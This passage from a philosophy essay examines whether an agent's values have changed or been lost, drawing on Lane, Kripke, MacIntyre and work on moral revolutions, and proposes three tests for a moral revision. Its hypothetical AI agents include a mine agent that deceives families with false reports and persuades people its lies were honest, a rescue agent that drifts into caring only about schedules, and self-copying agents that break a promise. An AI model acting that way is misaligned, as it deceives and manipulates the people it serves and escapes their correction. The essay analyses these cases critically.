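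Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, objects that uncertainty and heated argument are signs of healthy inquiry. Rival scientists stubbornly defend their theories, with their careers at stake, and this benefits science. Lane also thinks that a society's disorientation is more than the sum of its members' doubts. On his view, people can inquire together only if they already agree on what counts as applying a concept correctly. He calls this deep agreement and thinks disruption occurs when it breaks down.

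In 1940, two doctors might disagree about whether a patient had died at three o'clock or at four, but both would accept that the answer depended on when his heart stopped. Two doctors treating a patient on a ventilator in 1955 could agree on every measurement and still have no shared way to settle whether he was dead, and another test would not have helped.

Lane's account explains this difference better than one based on uncertainty alone. But the two accounts are closer than he suggests, because Nickel and colleagues also say that people talked past one another and needed a new concept. Lane probably goes too far when he says that inquiry cannot progress without deep agreement. Doctors, surgeons and theologians argued for over a decade and reached a result that most of them could accept, so they must still have agreed about a good deal. More likely, their agreement broke down on one point,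 and they relied on what they still agreed about to resolve it.

### Why a rule does not settle its own application

Lane's view that agreement is fundamental comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule and from Saul Kripke's interpretation of them. Suppose Mary has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that to go on as before, she should have answered 5, because her rule all along has been to add two numbers if both are smaller than 57 and otherwise to answer 5. Her past answers fit this rule as well as they fit addition, so she can't use them to prove him wrong.

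Mary might reply that she had a method in mind, such as putting two heaps of stones together and counting them. But the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. If she gives him a rule for interpreting the word, he can reinterpret that too, and so on without end, much as in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. But being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it correct. If it did, she could never make a mistake.

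Lane concludes that understanding a rule does not settle in advance how it applies to every future case. Mary's answer is correct because the people around her agree, without having to think about it, on what counts as adding. Similarly, before the ventilator, doctors' use of "dead" fitted both "the heart has stopped for good" and "the brain has stopped for good", because each soon followed the other. According to Lane, nothing in the doctors' minds had already determined which of these they should go by once one could happen without the other.

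Simon Blackburn objected that views of this kind only move the problem from the individual to the group. If Mary can't make her answer correct just by feeling sure of it, it is unclear how a whole community could. Lane answers that people justify themselves to one another, so a group can correct its members, even though nobody can correct the group. He accepts the surprising consequence that a way of going on counts as having been correct all along if people come to recognise it as correct, and otherwise never was.

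This is worrying if a superhuman agent can influence what people recognise. If the agent at the mine spent 30 years persuading everyone that its false reports had been honest, Lane's view seems to imply that they would then have been honest all along. He leaves it to ethics to decide whether a particular change is progress, but the people deciding would be the ones the agent had persuaded. His view also implies, oddly, that an agent that revises its concepts alone could not apply them correctly or incorrectly, because nobody shares its practice. Making a million copies of itself that all agreed with it would not help, because their agreement would not be an independent check.

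Lane concedes that his account can't explain how a new technology causes disruption. If our agreement has no deeper basis, nothing explains why it breaks down in one case and not in another. He therefore calls technologies "occasions" for disruption, not its causes, and doubts that we can anticipate it. This may concede too much, because we can sometimes predict that a technology will separate things a concept treats as going together, as the ventilator separated two signs of death that had nearly always occurred together. A promise, for example, has always bound one person with one body and one memory. If agents can copy themselves, we can expect people to be unsure who has broken a promise, even if we can't predict what they will decide.

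### MacIntyre's test

People who have settled on a new way of applying their concepts may wonder whether it is an improvement. Alasdair MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (2012; first published in 1977) offers a test. The essay begins with a man who thinks his employers value him highly and is suddenly fired. Everything he took as evidence of their regard now seems open to another interpretation. He resolves the crisis when he can tell a new story that explains both how he could reasonably have held his old belief and how it misled him so badly.

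MacIntyre applies the same test to scientific theories and other frameworks. A new framework succeeds if it explains both why people had to reject or modify the old one and why the old one had been credible. He also requires it to solve the problems that caused the crisis and to have some basic continuity with what came before. According to Grant, people in such a crisis can recognise that a rival tradition is better than their own when the rival helps them see why their tradition produced problems it couldn't solve, overcomes those problems, and is not in crisis itself.

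The concept of brain death does fairly well by this test. It explains why doctors had relied on the loss of a heartbeat, an excellent sign of death as long as the heart and brain failed together, and why they could no longer rely on it once ventilators could keep hearts beating. Critics complain that the Harvard committee was too concerned with making organs available. MacIntyre could accept that they might be right, because he thinks the most we can claim for a framework is that it is the best account so far. *More about MacIntyre* (2006), a blog post by David Corfield, describes MacIntyre's contrast between Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers that she was wrong and settles on what she takes to be the truth, and Hamlet, whose standards of truth are themselves in question. MacIntyre thinks philosophers have usually been too much like Emma.

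An agent can pass part of this test without having learned anything. A man who joins a cult can often explain why he used to believe his friends and how they misled him. The agent at the mine could likewise say that humans value honesty because they need to rely on one another, and that this made the prohibition on deceit seem unconditional. To pass the whole test, it would also have to say which problem within human morality its revision solved. It could not answer that honesty slows down the drilling, because that is a problem with the schedule rather than with honesty.

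### What moral revolutions preserve

Research on human moral revolutions suggests that morality can change a great deal without disappearing. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, reviews about twenty years of this research. Robert Baker distinguishes moral drift, which nobody intends, from reform, which improves an existing moral framework, and revolution, which replaces it. Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that people often look back after a revolution and ask, "What were we thinking?"

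Klenk and colleagues point out that we can find our ancestors' behaviour baffling and still share their concepts and standards. In the case of duelling, people reinterpreted gentlemanly honour and went on caring about it. But some moral revolutions may go deeper. Philip Kitcher suggests that people might be unable to justify a revolutionary change by their earlier standards. If so, we should not conclude that an agent has lost its morality just because its former self would have rejected its new values.

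A moral revolution can also make things worse. Baker counts Nazi medical ethics as the result of a moral revolution, though a horrible one. Philosophers approve of most of the other changes they have studied, so this research may make moral revolutions look better than they usually are. Whether an agent still has a morality is a separate question from whether that morality is good.

### Three tests for a revision

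These cases suggest three tests of whether an agent has changed its morality or lost it:

- **Defensible steps:** could the agent defend each change by standards it held just before making it?
- **Explained errors:** can it explain what was wrong with its old views and why they had seemed right?
- **Recognisable disputes:** does it still see the old moral disputes as disputes, with something to be said on each side?

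We can try them on the two human cases and on the imaginary rescue agent that replaced its values one at a time until it cared only about schedules and clear sites.

| | Defensible steps | Explained errors | Recognisable disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who adopted brain death | Mostly. They kept the rule about taking organs only from the dead. | Yes. The heartbeat was a good sign until ventilators could sustain it. | Yes. They could still argue about when to stop treatment. |
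| Plenty Coups | Yes. He relied on an established practice of seeking guidance from dreams. | The old standard was not an error, but he could explain why it no longer worked. | Yes. He and Sitting Bull could argue about honour. |
| The rescue agent | Yes. Its remaining values supported each change. | No. It can say only that its old values interfere with its present ones. | No. It sees nothing to weigh against the schedule. |

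The rescue agent's last and most revealing failure is in how it treats moral disagreement. People have long disagreed about whether to tell a dying man the truth, because honesty and kindness can both matter to him. The agent could predict what each side would say better than either side could, but it would treat the dispute only as something to predict and perhaps manage, as we might treat a quarrel between two ants. By these tests, it has lost its morality, although it had a reason for every step.

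Another agent might decide that deceiving the families was right because a week of hope was worth more to them than a week of knowing the truth. If it could explain why people usually overvalue the truth in such cases, and still take seriously the widow's complaint that she had a right to know, it would pass all three tests, and its view would be a moral one even if we thought it mistaken.

### A chain of acceptable steps can end anywhere

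The rescue agent shows why the test of defensible steps is not enough. If each revision kept 95 per cent of what remained of the agent's original moral concerns, no single revision would alarm anyone, but after 50 revisions only about 8 per cent (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of those concerns would be left. Someone who compared each version only with the one before might never notice the loss.

The other tests help because they compare the end of the chain with its beginning. The final version must be able to explain the errors of the first and recognise its disputes. Even together, the three tests don't determine where a chain ends. Two agents that started with the same values could pass them all and finish with different moral views, as two human societies with a common ancestor might. The tests only rule out endings that are no longer connected to the original questions.

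A stricter rule would require the agent's first version to approve of its last. This would prevent the agent from drifting into indifference, but it would also rule out many human moral changes that we value. A slaveholder might never have approved of abolition. It seems fairer to require only that the first version could have come to understand the last version's reasons, even if it would have rejected them. But a superhuman agent's reasons might be too difficult for its earlier self to follow, and then this rule would be of little use.

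### Gradual and sudden routes to the same values

Suppose one agent reaches a new set of values through 50 years of argument with itself and with humans. Another agent starts with the same values as the first, but a technical fault replaces them in a second with exactly the values the first agent reached. The two agents now make the same choices, so if one is cruel to somebody, the other would have been equally cruel in its place.

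Only the agent that took 50 years passes the test of defensible steps. The other acquired new values without changing its mind, like a man who becomes generous after a blow to the head. It might still pass the other two tests, which depend on what it can now explain and recognise. It could study the first agent's records and accept the same reasons. It would then have reasons to keep its values, although those reasons were not why it acquired them. Similarly, someone who guesses a theorem and later reads the proof knows that the theorem is true.

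The history may still matter for the agent's identity and for whether we should trust it. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative and the philosophy of science* (2018), a blog post about MacIntyre's essay, discusses whether someone who had replaced all their beliefs would still be the same person, and suggests that a story connecting the old beliefs to the new ones provides continuity. The agent that took 50 years has such a story, and has also shown how it responds to objections. If the other agent's values are good, that is luck, and another fault may replace them.

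Speed alone does not distinguish the two routes. Appiah describes a moral revolution as a large change in a short time, while Nigel Pleasants thinks moral revolutions are often slow and piecemeal. Klenk and colleagues suggest that a revolution may build slowly and then change behaviour suddenly. An agent that thinks roughly 55,000 times as fast as a human could go through 50 years of reflection in eight hours. The change would be gradual for the agent, but everyone else would find a different agent in charge of the mine the next morning.

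### When only the observers are disoriented

The people at the mine might then be disoriented even though the agent was not. Nickel and colleagues describe something similar, which they call differential disruption. When home pregnancy tests appeared in the 1970s, many couples welcomed them, while doctors worried that women would use them incorrectly or misread the results. The same technology raised different questions for different people and troubled some much less than others.

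Suppose the agent promises a miner's son that it will attend the funeral. During the night it revises its values and divides into three agents, each with all its memories. None of them attends. The agents have a precise rule for assigning duties after a division, and it required none of them to go. The son does not know whether all three broke the promise, only one did, or the agent that made it no longer exists. He knows all the facts, as the doctors did in 1955, but he and his neighbours have no agreed way to apply the concept of a broken promise.

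The son may be confused only because his concept of a promise developed among beings who can't divide, so his confusion doesn't show that the agents have lost their morality. Their confidence doesn't show that they have kept it either, since they might be confident only because they have stopped caring about him. Springer's warning about calling people disoriented applies here too. If the son called the agents disoriented, he might be blaming them for a gap in his own concepts.

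He could learn more by asking them to explain what is troubling him. If they could say why his father's generation had needed promises, why division makes the concept hard to apply, and what he might fairly hold against each of them, he would have some reason to think they had changed their morality rather than lost it. But they could also have learned to give such explanations because doing so calms people down. He would feel less lost either way, so his relief would not be good evidence. It would be better evidence if the explanation led them to do something they had no other reason to do, such as visiting the grave.

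Humans can develop new concepts without waiting for the agents to supply them. Plenty Coups found a thinner concept of courage that fitted a life without war, and we might do the same for honesty. For example, we could call an agent dishonest if it deliberately gives people false beliefs by means they would object to if they understood them. This would cover an agent that misleads people by playing sounds or arranging events, without making a statement. It would also cover the agent at the mine, because the families would have objected if they had known why they were hearing about the knocking.
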